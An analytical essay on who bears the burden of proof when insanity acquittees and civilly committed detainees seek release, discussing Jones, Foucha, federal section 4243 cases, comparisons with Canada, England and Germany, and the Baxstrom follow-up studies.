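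Justice John Paul Stevens reached a similar result in a one-paragraph dissent. He reasoned that an insanity plea, like a guilty plea, admits the conduct and can justify confinement for as long as the legislature allows as punishment, provided that the acquittee gets a fair chance to prove he has recovered. After that year, Stevens would have presumed that Jones was entitled to his freedom and required the state to prove otherwise.

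## Who must prove what at a release hearing

Under Stevens's proposal, the state would have had to prove its case against Jones once he had spent a year in hospital. American law usually requires the state to prove that someone is dangerous in order to commit him, but then requires him to prove that he is safe in order to leave.

Under federal law on sex offenders, for example, the government must prove by clear and convincing evidence that a prisoner is a "sexually dangerous person" before it can keep him past the end of his sentence. If he later asks for release, he must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that he no longer is one. If we again take clear and convincing evidence to mean 75%, and today's evidence puts the probability that a man is dangerous at 60%, the government couldn't commit him at the end of a prison sentence. But if it had committed him five years ago, he couldn't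 win release on the same evidence.

Judge McGowan justified shifting the burden in *Waite* on the ground that the government has already proved its case once. That is a good reason to give the earlier finding some weight. But a judge who puts the probability of danger at 60% has presumably already counted that finding, so shifting the burden because of it counts it twice.

The justification is weaker still for insanity acquittees, since the state may never have proved present illness or danger. *Jones* didn't settle who should bear the burden of proof when they seek release. The Court noted in a footnote that Jones had not sought release on the ground that he was well or harmless, so it did not need to decide whether the release procedures were constitutional.

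### Foucha v. Louisiana

The U.S. Supreme Court decided a release case in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992). Terry Foucha had entered a married couple's home with a .357 revolver, intending to steal. He chased the couple out and fired at police officers as he fled. Two doctors reported that he had been unable to tell right from wrong at the time, and in October 1984 a judge found him not guilty by reason of insanity. The judge also found that he was still insane and a menace to others, and committed him to the East Feliciana Forensic Facility.

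Louisiana committed every insanity acquittee who could not prove that he was not dangerous, whether or not he was still ill. An acquittee who later sought release had to prove the same thing.

In 1988 the hospital's superintendent recommended Foucha's release. A panel of three doctors reported that he had shown no evidence of mental illness since his admission. They unanimously recommended conditional discharge, which would require him to be on probation, avoid drugs and alcohol, take random urine tests, visit a substance abuse clinic regularly, and have or look for a job. The panel was also supposed to judge whether he was dangerous, but it made no express finding on that in its report.

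The trial judge then consulted the two doctors who had examined Foucha before his trial. They reported that his illness was in remission, but that they could not certify that he wouldn't be a menace if released. One of them, Dr. Ritter, testified that Foucha had probably arrived with a drug-induced psychosis, had recovered from it, and was in "good shape" mentally. Foucha also had an antisocial personality, which Ritter described as untreatable and not a mental disease, and he had been in several altercations at the hospital. When asked whether Foucha would be dangerous, Ritter said he would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that Foucha wouldn't be. Both sides agreed that the other doctor would have given essentially the same testimony.

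No witness testified that Foucha would be dangerous. The judge nevertheless ruled that he was and sent him back to the hospital. The Louisiana Supreme Court upheld the ruling because Foucha had not carried his burden of proof.

A refusal to certify is poor evidence of danger because a careful doctor could give the same answer about almost anyone. A psychiatrist who thinks a man has a 5% chance of hurting somebody can't certify that he is safe, and neither can one who thinks the chance is 60%. Doctors may also be cautious because people will blame them if a patient they vouched for kills someone, but are unlikely to notice if a harmless patient stays in hospital. The altercations, which had sent Foucha to a maximum security section within the two months before the hearing, were better evidence than Ritter's answer. But nobody explained how likely he was, given those altercations, to attack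 someone outside, and Louisiana's rule didn't require anyone to.

### The Court's reasons

The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, took *Jones* to mean that a state may hold an insanity acquittee only while he is both ill and dangerous. Louisiana didn't claim that Foucha was still ill, so the insanity verdict no longer justified keeping him in a psychiatric hospital.

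Louisiana argued that Foucha's antisocial personality made him dangerous. Justice White answered that the kind of confinement must bear some reasonable relation to its purpose, so the state shouldn't hold a man as a mental patient if he has no mental illness. The Court had held in *Vitek v. Jones* (1980) that even a convicted prisoner has a right to proper procedures before the state transfers him to a mental hospital.

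White also thought that a state must properly establish any new ground for holding someone. He relied on *Jackson v. Indiana*, a 1972 case about a deaf man who was unfit to stand trial and would never become fit. The Court had allowed Indiana to hold him only as long as it took to find out whether he would become fit. To keep him longer, the state had to give him the protections of a civil commitment hearing.

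White then considered the grounds on which a state may confine people. Louisiana couldn't punish Foucha, because it hadn't convicted him. It couldn't hold him as a civil patient, because it hadn't proved by clear and convincing evidence that he was mentally ill and dangerous. If he had assaulted other patients, the state could have prosecuted him, and White had little doubt it could have convicted him if he was sane at the time.

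The remaining possibility was preventive detention, for which Louisiana relied on *United States v. Salerno*. In that 1987 decision, the Court had upheld a federal law that lets judges jail some arrestees before trial because they are dangerous. The law applies only to certain serious offences, such as violent crimes and major drug offences. The government must first show probable cause that the arrestee committed the crime, and then prove by clear and convincing evidence, at a full adversarial hearing, that no conditions of release can reasonably keep other people safe. The detention can't last long, because federal law sets strict time limits for bringing the case to trial, after which the arrestee either goes free or serves a sentence.

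Louisiana's scheme had none of these limits. It covered every insanity acquittee, the state didn't have to prove anything, and confinement could last for life. White pointed out that many convicted criminals probably have a personality disorder like Foucha's. Louisiana releases them when their sentences end, without requiring them to prove they are safe.

The contrast with *Salerno* shows that the Court wasn't objecting to preventive detention as such. The government may sometimes confine a person who isn't ill, simply because he is dangerous. But in *Salerno*, where the Court approved detention, the government bore the burden of proof, had to meet a high standard, and could hold the person only for a limited time.

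White also departed from *Addington* and *Jones*, in which the Court had resolved psychiatry's uncertainty against the individual. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *Foucha*, argued that psychiatric opinion was too imprecise to require Foucha's release. White replied that courts rely on the same kind of opinion when they commit people. He added that Thomas himself seemed willing to rely on it, since Thomas would have kept Foucha in hospital on the basis of a psychiatrist's hesitation. White's reply seems right, because if psychiatrists can't tell who is dangerous, their refusal to vouch for someone is no more informative than their willingness to do so.

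### O'Connor's vote and the dissents

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote the majority needed, read the decision more narrowly. She did not join White's separate argument that Louisiana had denied Foucha equal protection by treating him worse than convicts who had finished their sentences. She also wrote that the Court had not ruled out Louisiana's confining dangerous acquittees who had regained their sanity.

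O'Connor thought that the finding that an acquittee had committed a crime set him apart from ordinary citizens, and that judges should defer to a legislature that still considered him dangerous after he recovered. A state might therefore be able to confine him if it tailored the kind and length of detention to the danger. It could not hold him as a mental patient without some medical justification, or treat all acquittees alike whatever their crimes. If the only evidence of danger was a minor or nonviolent crime, his interest in liberty might well outweigh the state's interest in holding him. She also seriously questioned whether a state could keep a sane acquittee longer than the maximum sentence for his crime. Jones would have benefited from both limits if he had recovered. O'Connor didn't specify who would bear the burden of proof under such a law.

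Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, objected that the majority had treated a criminal case as a civil one. The state had to prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt before insanity became relevant, and Kennedy thought this allowed it to confine Foucha on any reasonable basis. He did not think Foucha's rights should depend on whether Louisiana called the verdict "not guilty by reason of insanity" or "guilty but insane". Kennedy considered Foucha's present sanity irrelevant because the state was confining him for his past conduct rather than for any future danger.

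Kennedy also disputed what the verdict had established about Foucha's illness. The court had acquitted Jones under a test of whether mental illness had caused the crime, while Louisiana's test was only whether the defendant could tell right from wrong. Foucha's acquittal therefore didn't show that he had committed the burglary because of his illness. This seems to weaken the state's case as well as White's, because the presumption that an acquittee remains ill and dangerous depends on a connection between the illness and the crime.

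The most difficult point for the majority was Kennedy's comparison with parole. Many parole systems required a prisoner to show that he wouldn't endanger the public, and few people thought that unconstitutional. Foucha had also been held for less than a third of the maximum sentence for his offences. But a prisoner who is denied parole is still released when his sentence ends, while Foucha had no sentence and so no set release date. White noted that Kennedy had cited no authority for holding a convict indefinitely after his fixed term because he might commit other crimes. Kennedy's argument would support a rule like the one Stevens proposed in *Jones*, with the burden on the acquittee until the maximum sentence has passed. It less clearly supports Louisiana's rule, which had no time limit.

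Kennedy also suspected that Foucha had faked his insanity, because the hospital panel had found no sign of mental illness since his admission. That is possible, though a drug-induced psychosis could also have ended before he arrived.

Thomas, joined by Rehnquist and Justice Antonin Scalia, dissented from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision. He pointed out that Louisiana had taken its rule from the Model Penal Code, an influential set of model criminal laws, and that Foucha could ask for a new hearing every year. He also complained that the majority never made clear what was wrong with the rule. Some passages of White's opinion suggest that a state can't confine acquittees who have recovered, and others suggest that it can't confine them indefinitely in a mental hospital.

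Thomas has a point, because the remedy depends on the constitutional problem. If the problem is the hospital, Louisiana could move Foucha to another kind of institution. If it is the burden of proof, Louisiana could hold a new hearing and prove that he is dangerous. If a sane acquittee's dangerousness is never a sufficient ground, no hearing would help. Given O'Connor's vote, that last position had no majority. White had a good reply about the 1962 Model Penal Code, because the Code's own later commentary expressed doubt that a state could constitutionally keep an acquittee in custody solely because he was dangerous.

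### The definition of illness after Foucha

White accepted that a state may initially commit an insanity acquittee without meeting the civil standard, as *Jones* had allowed. *Foucha* also concerned a man the state no longer claimed was ill. States can therefore still require an acquittee who remains ill to prove that he isn't dangerous, and the protection in *Foucha* depends on how the law defines illness.

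Foucha benefited from Ritter's testimony that an antisocial personality is not a mental disease, and from Louisiana's decision not to argue otherwise. But in *United States v. Beatty* (2011), a man acquitted of bank robbery argued that his current diagnosis, antisocial personality disorder, was not a mental disease or defect under the federal statute, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, still upheld the refusal to release him unconditionally. He had a long history of other diagnoses, and his earlier conditional releases had ended because he broke conditions about substance abuse.

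Federal appeals judges have also held that "mental disease or defect" is a legal term for the court to apply, so doctors' classifications don't settle whether a condition qualifies. A judge can therefore avoid the result in *Foucha* by ruling that a personality disorder is a mental disease or defect. The person seeking release then still has the burden of proof, although his condition may be the same as Foucha's.

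### The federal rule

Section 4243 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code sets the rule for federal insanity acquittees. Outside Washington, D.C., federal law had no procedure for committing them before 1984, so they went free unless a state committed them. Congress changed this after a jury acquitted John Hinckley, who had shot President Ronald Reagan.

Under section 4243, an acquittee goes to a suitable facility immediately after the verdict. The court orders a psychiatric or psychological examination and must normally hold a hearing within 40 days. To be released, the acquittee must prove that he does not have a present mental disease or defect that would cause him to pose a substantial risk of injuring someone or seriously damaging someone else's property. In principle, he can succeed by proving that he isn't ill, that he isn't dangerous, or that any danger he poses isn't caused by his illness.

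The standard of proof depends on the offence. If it involved injury, serious property damage or a substantial risk of either, the acquitted person must prove by clear and convincing evidence that his release would not pose such a risk. For any other offence, a preponderance of the evidence is enough. Suppose the evidence puts the probability that a man poses such a risk at 40%. If he was acquitted of passing a bad cheque, he is released, because he is more likely than not to be safe. If he was acquitted of assault, he stays confined, because he would have to bring that probability down to 25% if clear and convincing evidence is taken to mean a 75% probability.

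A lower threshold for confinement makes sense if a mistaken release would lead to worse harm, and a violent offence is some indication that it would. But the statute bases the standard on the past offence, not the harm the person is likely to cause now. Someone whose illness has made them more violent since a minor offence therefore faces an easier standard for release than someone who committed a serious offence long ago but now threatens only property.

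Commitment is the default under the subsection on what the court must do after the hearing. If the court "fails to find" that release would be safe, it must commit the acquittee, even if it doesn't find that he is dangerous. At the first hearing, the judge can order only unconditional release or indefinite commitment, according to *United States v. Samuel Conrad, III*, a decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. Someone who would be safe only with supervision and medication must therefore go into custody first.

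Conditional release becomes available later, when the director of the facility concludes that the acquittee has recovered enough and files a certificate with the court. The court can then discharge the acquittee or hold a hearing, at which the same standard applies. If the acquittee would be safe only with treatment, the court must release him on condition that he follows the prescribed treatment. Foucha's panel recommended something similar, but the Louisiana judge rejected it.

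*United States of America v. Joshua Richard Potenza* (2026), an Eleventh Circuit case, applied the preponderance standard. Potenza left voicemails for a former college roommate threatening to behead him and go after his wife and children, then travelled from Texas to the Alabama town where the man lived. A court found Potenza not guilty by reason of insanity. A psychologist, Paige Voehringer, later diagnosed him with bipolar disorder and narcissistic personality disorder. She considered him stable but expected his symptoms to come and go, and concluded that his unconditional release would create a substantial risk of injury or serious damage.

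Potenza's lawyer had several grounds for challenging Voehringer's assessment on cross-examination. Potenza had spent 19 months in custody and moved among 20 jails without hurting or, as far as Voehringer knew, threatening anyone, even when other inmates attacked him. He had taken no medication for bipolar disorder in that time. Voehringer had counted his resistance to treatment against him, but she admitted that she had never told him about the diagnosis or explained what treatment he needed. One of her two risk instruments counted a verbal threat as violence, although the statute concerns injury and serious damage. On the other, he scored higher than only about 40% of prison inmates.

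The trial court decided that Potenza had not carried his burden, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the decision in April 2026. The appeals judges considered Voehringer's opinion, Potenza's history of threats and broken protective orders, and the difficulty he would have finding housing and care. They asked only whether the trial court's finding was plausible, not whether they would have made the same one. This standard makes it harder for an acquittee to win on appeal, because a plausible finding that he failed to prove his safety can stand even if the evidence was close.

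The case differs from *Foucha* because Potenza had a current diagnosis of a serious illness, and an expert testified that he was dangerous and gave her reasons. Her testimony might have been enough to hold him even if the government had borne the burden of proof, but the judges didn't have to decide that.

### Returning people to custody

A court can return an acquittee on conditional release to custody if he breaks the terms of his treatment and his continued release would create a substantial risk. Section 4243 doesn't specify who must prove that risk. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Richard Austin Williams* (2023) put the burden on the acquittee.

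Williams believed that Boucherie, a brush manufacturer, had stolen his 1980s toothbrush design. In 1997 he threatened to mail the company a bomb. A court found him not guilty by reason of insanity, committed him, and released him nearly two years later on conditions that included taking his medication and leaving Boucherie alone. He repeatedly stopped taking the medication and contacted the company in 2005, 2008 and 2012. In spring 2021 he called its offices many times in one morning. Experts reported that he was psychotic and likely to break the conditions again. The trial court put the burden of proof on Williams, found that he posed a substantial risk, and recommitted him.

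Williams argued that Congress had expressly put the burden on the acquittee elsewhere in section 4243, so its silence about revocation meant that the government should bear the burden there. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton disagreed. A defendant must prove insanity at trial, and then prove that he is safe at his first hearing, at later release hearings, and when he asks a court to relax his conditions. Sutton saw no reason to shift the burden of proof on safety to the government just because the acquittee had broken those conditions, though the government must still prove the breach.

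Sutton also worried that if the government had to prove danger after a breach, an acquittee who disliked a condition would do better to break it than to ask the court to remove it. This is a reasonable concern, though it depends on acquittees being willing to risk arrest for a more favourable burden of proof.

The argument's more doubtful claim is that the verdict creates a presumption of danger that lasts until the person's final release. By 2021 Williams's verdict was more than twenty years old. Plenty of recent evidence showed that he was ill and posed a risk, and he offered almost nothing in reply, so he would probably have lost under either rule. But the presumption also applies to someone whose only recent failing is a missed appointment, if missing it breaches his treatment regimen. Once the government has proved the breach, he has to prove he is safe.

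The court in Williams's case assumed that he needed clear and convincing evidence because he hadn't challenged that standard, while Potenza needed only a preponderance because the government hadn't argued for more. Yet prosecutors had charged both men under the same statute, which prohibits sending threats across state lines. Neither court had to decide whether a threat involves a substantial risk of injury, which is an important question under section 4243.

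The burden is different under section 4246, which covers people who are too ill to stand trial and whom the government has proved dangerous. In *US v. Christopher Perkins* (2023), the Fourth Circuit required the government to justify revoking such a person's release by a preponderance of the evidence. The court recognised that keeping someone committed by mistake restrains his liberty without justification, while ending a commitment by mistake endangers him and the public. These errors are much the same under section 4243. Sutton explained that the government starts with the burden under section 4246 and keeps it, while an acquittee starts with the burden because he raised the insanity defence. That explains how the two rules fit the statutes, but it gives little reason to think a mistake about one group is worse than a mistake about the other.

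In August 2026 Judge Richardson wrote for the Fourth Circuit that a court can revoke conditional release under section 4243 only if the acquittee has broken his treatment regimen, and not because he has broken some other condition. In that case, *United States of America v. Danny T. Roney*, a man acquitted by reason of insanity of mailing threats to his former lawyer had later robbed a store at gunpoint while on conditional release. Four other federal appeals courts had read the law more broadly, at least in allowing conditions outside the regimen, while the Eleventh Circuit had taken the narrower view.

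Roney lost anyway. His order prohibited weapons, and the majority concluded that the ban was part of his treatment because his delusions sometimes made him violent. One judge agreed with the rule but would have sent the case back because the trial court had made no finding on whether the ban was part of the treatment.

The narrower rule fits *Foucha*. Richardson noted that the broader rule would seemingly let courts return acquittees to hospital without finding that they were mentally ill, though he thought the statute clear enough without that argument. If someone has recovered from his illness and goes on to commit crimes, the government can prosecute him. The narrower rule gives less protection to people who are still ill, because courts can treat many restrictions as part of their treatment.

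### Vandivere and repeated hearings

James Vandivere's case shows how the burden of proof moves after a civil commitment. *Burden of Proof in Federal Civil Commitment Release Hearings* (Miller-Bedell, Lish and Martinez, 2024) describes how the government sought to commit him as his sentence of nearly 20 years for sexually exploiting minors was ending. In 2016 the government proved by clear and convincing evidence that he was a sexually dangerous person. He asked for release in 2020, under a provision that doesn't specify who bears the burden.

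At the hearing, two government psychologists testified that Vandivere still met the definition of sexually dangerous, citing, among other things, his distorted understanding of sexual abuse and his poor problem-solving. Vandivere was over 70, and reoffending at that age is uncommon. One psychologist called him a "rare bird", perhaps one in a hundred, a thousand or a million. Vandivere's expert put his chance of reoffending at 5.9%, based on recent research. The trial court found that Vandivere had not proved by a preponderance of the evidence that he was no longer sexually dangerous.

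The 5.9% figure didn't settle the case, because the legal test is whether a person would have "serious difficulty" refraining from sexual violence or child molestation. The law sets no minimum probability that he will offend. The "rare bird" estimate is even less useful. It reflects how unusual the psychologist thought Vandivere was, and a range as wide as a hundred to a million suggests that the psychologist had no real basis for the numbers.

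The Fourth Circuit (2023) affirmed, reasoning that the burden normally falls on the party asking for relief, here Vandivere. The judges took the preponderance standard from the provision on hearings the hospital requests because they saw no reason to use a different one. Miller-Bedell and colleagues wonder what personal change a detainee could show to convince a court, given how strongly his original crimes will count against him.

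The rule that the party asking for relief bears the burden of proof doesn't explain much by itself. Vandivere was asking only because the government already had him in custody. A better justification for placing the burden on detainees is that they can ask repeatedly. In federal cases, as the Eleventh Circuit noted in Potenza's appeal, a committed person can file a new request once 180 days have passed since the last decision to keep him, which allows about ten hearings in five years. If each hearing had an independent 10% chance of mistakenly releasing a dangerous person, the chance of at least one mistaken release would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

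That figure is too high for real cases, since the hearings would share much of their evidence and the judges' mistakes would not be independent. But repeated hearings still give the detainee an advantage, and a somewhat heavier burden on him could offset it. The state could also limit how often he can apply, which would address the problem directly without requiring him to prove that he is safe.

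### Canada, England and Germany

Canada has no such presumption against an acquittee. In *Winko v. British Columbia* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a law that required an absolute discharge if a review board believed that the person was "not a significant threat to the safety of the public". Justice Beverley McLachlin's majority opinion held that a board that can't decide must also discharge him absolutely, because it has not found a significant threat. Read literally, the law seems to leave him under restrictions in that case.

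Neither side has to prove its case in the American sense, because the board itself must look for evidence both for and against restricting the person. McLachlin also defined a "significant threat" as a real risk of serious physical or psychological harm from criminal conduct. Neither a tiny risk of grave harm nor a high risk of trivial harm is enough. A Canadian board could not have held Foucha merely because a doctor refused to vouch for him, though it might have given more weight to his altercations. Winko, who had attacked two pedestrians with a knife, did not get an absolute discharge, because the evidence supported keeping him under conditions.

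England had the opposite default until 2001. Its Mental Health Act required a tribunal to discharge a patient if it was satisfied that he was *not* suffering from a mental disorder that justified detention. If the tribunal couldn't tell, he had no right to discharge. In *H v Mental Health Review Tribunal*, the Court of Appeal declared this incompatible with the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention requires the authorities to reliably establish a disorder that justifies detention, and the court held that this applies to keeping a patient as well as admitting him.

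The government amended the Act later that year, reversing the default by moving one word. A tribunal must now discharge the patient if it is *not* satisfied that he has such a disorder. For offenders under special restrictions, the discharge can still be conditional, and the authorities can recall them to hospital. An uncertain tribunal therefore has an option between detention and unconditional release, which an American judge lacks at the first hearing under section 4243.

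In Germany, the default changes after ten years of preventive detention, which applies to convicted offenders who have served their sentences but whom a court considers dangerous. During the first ten years, a court suspends the detention because of reduced risk only if it can expect the detainee not to commit further serious offences. After that, the criminal code requires the court to end the detention unless there is a danger that he will commit serious offences that cause victims grave physical or psychological harm. In 2004 the Federal Constitutional Court treated release after ten years as the rule and continued detention as an exception that requires a positive finding of danger.

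After ten years in custody, the original evidence is older and the detainee has already lost a great deal because of a prediction that may have been wrong, though the time served doesn't prove that he is safe. The German rule also narrows the kind of harm that counts, so a detainee who is likely to commit serious thefts could be held in year nine and released under supervision in year eleven. Brennan and Stevens wanted a similar change for Jones, but would have tied its date to the maximum sentence for his crime.

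### The rules compared

Evidence is evenly balanced in this table when it gives the decision-maker as much reason to think the person is safe as to think he is dangerous. The entry for England uses the ordinary civil standard, which applies in these tribunals. In Canada and Germany, the decision-maker investigates the facts, so neither side formally bears the burden of proof.

| Rule | Who must prove what | Standard | Result if the evidence is evenly balanced |
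|---|---|---|---|
| American civil commitment | State proves illness and danger | Clear and convincing evidence | Person stays free |
| Federal pretrial detention | Government proves that no release conditions would be safe enough | Clear and convincing evidence | Release until trial |
| Civil recommitment of an acquittee who is no longer ill, after *Foucha* | State proves present illness and danger | Clear and convincing evidence | Release |
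| Section 4243, offence involving injury, serious damage or a substantial risk of either | Acquittee proves safety | Clear and convincing evidence | Continued confinement |
| Section 4243, other offences | Acquittee proves safety | Preponderance | Continued confinement |
| Section 4243, revocation in the Sixth Circuit | Government proves the breach, then acquittee proves safety | Clear and convincing evidence of safety, assumed in Williams's case | Return to custody, if the government has proved the breach |
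| Section 4246, revocation in the Fourth Circuit | Government proves danger | Preponderance | Release continues |
| Federal sex offender commitment, release hearing in the Fourth Circuit | Detainee proves he is no longer sexually dangerous | Preponderance | Continued confinement |
| Canada | Neither side; board must find a significant threat | Positive finding based on the evidence | Absolute discharge |
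| England since 2001 | Those seeking detention prove a disorder that justifies it | More likely than not | Discharge, sometimes with conditions and recall |
| Germany, first ten years | Neither side; court must expect no further serious offences | Favourable prediction | Continued detention |
| Germany, after ten years | Neither side; court must find a danger of grave harm | Positive finding of danger | Release under supervision |

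## Why behaviour in custody is weak evidence about behaviour after release

A detainee who has to prove that he is safe usually has little to offer except his record in custody. Joshua Potenza lost even though, as far as anyone knew, he had hurt nobody in 19 months of moving between jails. There are reasons to doubt how much good behaviour in custody shows about behaviour after release, though the result looks harsh.

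A locked ward or a prison takes away most of what a dangerous person would need to hurt someone. He has no gun and little chance to get drunk, and staff step in when an argument starts. He also usually can't reach the person he is angry with. Potenza had threatened a former roommate, who wasn't in the jails where he was held. A man who is dangerous only to one person, or only when he drinks, may behave as well in custody as one who is dangerous to nobody.

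Bad conduct in custody is more informative than good conduct, because it happens despite supervision. But a crowded ward can provoke fights that would never happen at home, so altercations like Terry Foucha's don't reliably show that someone would be a danger to the public.

### Medication

Antipsychotic drugs make good behaviour even harder to interpret. In a footnote to his dissent in *Jones*, the U.S. Supreme Court case about the attempted theft of a jacket, Justice Brennan wrote that these drugs can suppress the visible signs of schizophrenia and make patients docile, but don't cure the illness. A patient who is calm on the drugs therefore can't show that he would stay calm without them.

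Jones's treatment shows the difficulty. When the hospital reported that he was fit for trial, he was taking 400 milligrams a day of Thorazine, an early antipsychotic. By his hearing about three months later, the dose was 900 milligrams, which the hospital's psychologist called "sort of a heavy dose". She also testified that Jones didn't always respond positively to his surroundings and took little part in informal activities on the ward. The government used this as evidence that he hadn't recovered, but Brennan thought a man on that much medication was unlikely to participate actively in anything.

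Jones had no obvious way to help his case for release. If he was calm, the drugs might explain it, and the hospital could call withdrawn behaviour a sign of illness. When he became disruptive in the hospital's civil division the next year, the staff moved him back to the forensic division.

Brennan's point has a limit, though. A patient doesn't need to be safe without medication if he will keep taking it, so the practical question is whether he will do so without supervision. *Criminal Recidivism in Inmates with Mental Illness and Substance Use Disorders* cites CATIE, a large trial of antipsychotics in which nearly 75% of patients stopped their medication within 18 months. Some stopped one drug to try another, so the figure doesn't mean that three quarters went untreated. But good behaviour on a ward where staff hand out the drugs doesn't show whether a patient will keep taking them after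 release.

### Prisoners who couldn't take the courses

Sometimes the authorities know what evidence would help a detainee and don't give him the chance to produce it. An indeterminate sentence meant to protect the public came into force in England in April 2005. The judge set a minimum term, often a short one, after which the prisoner stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that the public no longer needed protection from him. In practice, the Board wanted to see that he had completed courses on the causes of his offending, such as drinking or anger.

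The government had assumed that the new sentence would need no extra resources. The European Court of Human Rights' *James, Wells and Lee v. the United Kingdom* (2012) describes how this assumption affected three men.

Brett James had pleaded guilty to wounding, and the sentencing judge accepted that he was dangerous, particularly when he drank. His minimum term was two years, less the time he had already spent in custody. At Doncaster prison he took every course he could, including a short one on alcohol and one on first aid. Reports on him recommended three others, on thinking skills, substance abuse and anger, but he couldn't take any of them at Doncaster. He was thirty-fifth on the waiting list for a prison in Manchester that handled such cases. The plan there had been for at most 131 prisoners serving life or indeterminate sentences, but by January 2007 there were 192. One of the prison's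 governors complained that staff now seemed mostly to write reports and could hardly do their "real" job of assessing risk.

Nicholas Wells had a minimum term of one year. When his case reached the Parole Board, almost eight months after that term ended, he had done none of the relevant courses because his prison didn't offer them. The Board accepted that this wasn't his fault, but it didn't think it was responsible for making up for the prison service's failings. It refused to release him because he couldn't demonstrate any reduction in risk. Jeffrey Lee, whose minimum term was nine months, waited 25 months after it expired to reach a prison where he could begin the work.

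Lord Phillips, who heard James's case in the English Court of Appeal, said that a course may change a prisoner so that he stops being dangerous, and that it also gives the authorities a chance to assess him. He thought that without a plan and some monitoring of the prisoner's progress, a Parole Board review would be an empty exercise, its outcome already decided.

The European judges held unanimously that the men's detention had been arbitrary from the end of their minimum terms until the authorities took steps to get them to suitable courses. If a state holds someone purely because of the risk he poses, it has to give him a real opportunity for rehabilitation. The government objected that such a ruling could free dangerous offenders before anyone had dealt with their problems. The judges replied that these men's dangerousness came largely from the statute, which had required sentencing courts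 to assume a risk if the offender had a relevant previous conviction.

This seems right, because a burden of proof is only fair if the person who bears it can obtain the evidence. But the ruling didn't establish that any of the three was safe. The judges awarded them between €3,000 and €8,000 for distress and declined to assume that they would have been released sooner if they had been given the courses. According to the government, the Parole Board considered Lee's case in full in 2010 and found that he still didn't meet the test for release. Completing a course in prison is also behaviour in custody. Finishing one on anger shows that a man can sit through it and say sensible things, which is some evidence in his favour, but he hasn't yet had to use what he learned in a place like a pub.

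### Mistakes that nobody discovers

If custody is a poor test, hospitals and courts can learn from experience which patients are dangerous only by seeing what the people they release do. When a released patient attacks someone, the mistake becomes known, but when a hospital keeps a patient who would never have hurt anyone, the mistake goes unnoticed because the result looks the same as correctly holding a dangerous one.

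We can observe whether someone is violent after release only if an earlier decision-maker chose to release them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where the "label" is the outcome. Suppose a hospital has 200 patients, and its doctors release the 100 they consider safest. If five of those attack someone, the doctors know they were wrong about 5% of the people they released. They don't know how often they were wrong about the 100 they kept. The hospital's records would be the same whether 80 of those patients would have attacked someone or only eight.

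Doctors also become more cautious each time a released patient attacks someone, but nothing ever shows them that they have been too cautious. Brennan suspected that hospital staff already lean towards holding people. He pointed out that the psychologist at Jones's hearing first called Jones a danger and then explained, "We would like to keep him still at the hospital and work with him."

Finding out how many of the 100 were dangerous would require releasing them, which no hospital would do as an experiment. Courts have occasionally created something close to that experiment unintentionally.

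### The Baxstrom patients

Johnnie Baxstrom went to prison in New York for assault in the late 1950s. Officials moved him to Dannemora, a prison hospital for mentally ill convicts, and kept him there after his sentence ended in December 1961 because state psychiatrists considered him too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. In 1966 the Supreme Court held that New York had denied him the protections that other people facing commitment received. A jury then found that he didn't need to be in hospital at all. He left in May and died in June during epileptic seizures. Rappeport's *A Response to "Implications from the Baxstrom Experience"* mentions evidence that he hadn't been taking his medication.

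The ruling covered many more people than Baxstrom. New York had to move 967 patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to 18 civil ones. Psychiatrists had judged these patients unsuitable for civil hospitals, so the transfer tested a group that would normally go untested. The civil hospitals set up secure wards and offered their staff judo training.

In 1970, the sociologist Henry Steadman and his colleagues began following up the patients, studying a random sample of 199 men and all 47 women. Steadman reports in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* that the patients caused much less trouble than most people had expected. After about four and a half years, half were still in civil hospitals, a third were living in the community and 14% had died. Only 26 of all 967 patients had ever returned to a hospital for the criminally insane. In the sample, 20% had some record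 of assault over the four years, in hospital or outside.

The figures most relevant to release decisions are for the 121 people in the sample whom the hospitals released. They spent an average of 28.5 months in the community. Police arrested 21 of them, or 17%, and courts convicted nine. Only three of the convictions were for felonies: a robbery, a large theft and possession of a dangerous weapon.

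Arrests are a poor measure of violence. Many of the patients' arrests were for things like public drunkenness, and some violent patients went back to hospital without being arrested. Steadman's team later looked at what 98 released patients had done and found that 14 had been violent towards another person. Only seven of those cases had led to an arrest. A follow-up based on police records would have missed the other seven, and unreported assaults don't appear in any record.

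Steadman concluded that the patients were not very dangerous. Whether that is right depends on how one weighs the harm to the people they attacked against the confinement of patients who would not have been violent. One released patient in seven committed a violent act. The other six did not, as far as anyone could tell, yet the state had held the patients in hospitals for the criminally insane for an average of 14 years. Under the cost formula, a one-in-seven chance justifies confinement only if a mistaken release is more than six times as bad as a mistaken detention. Some people would accept that ratio for a killing, but most of these acts were presumably less serious.

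The psychiatrists seem to have had a rough idea of which patients were riskier, but to have greatly overestimated the risk. In the two years before the ruling, they had approved 359 other patients for transfer from the same hospitals. Of those, 6% had a recorded assault in their first four years, compared with 20% of the Baxstrom patients. Among patients later released to the community, 12% of the approved group were rearrested, compared with 17% of the Baxstrom group. The approved patients were also about ten years older on average, which may explain much of the difference.

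### What the transfers couldn't show

The Baxstrom patients were 47 years old on average, and violence declines with age. Rappeport, a psychiatrist, argued that the original predictions might have been outdated rather than wrong. He wrote that all of these patients had been assaultive in the past. If the hospitals had released them after four years instead of 14, the predictions might have looked much more accurate. He also thought that people who have been through a long and unpleasant confinement will try hard not to go back.

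This is a fair defence of the doctors who first examined these patients, but a weak one of the system that held them afterwards. In 1966, people were still being held in maximum security because of a prediction that was reasonable in 1952. Nobody had discovered that it was out of date, because the only way to find out was to release the patients.

The court order also only partly solved this problem, because it moved the patients to civil hospitals, where doctors still decided who could go home. The people released may therefore have been the safer ones. Steadman found some evidence against this, since patients with a record of assault left almost as often as those without one. Having somebody outside who still took an interest in them made more difference to whether they were released. But that support, such as a sister willing to live with them, may also have helped them do better after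 release. Half the patients never left, so we don't know how they would have behaved outside.

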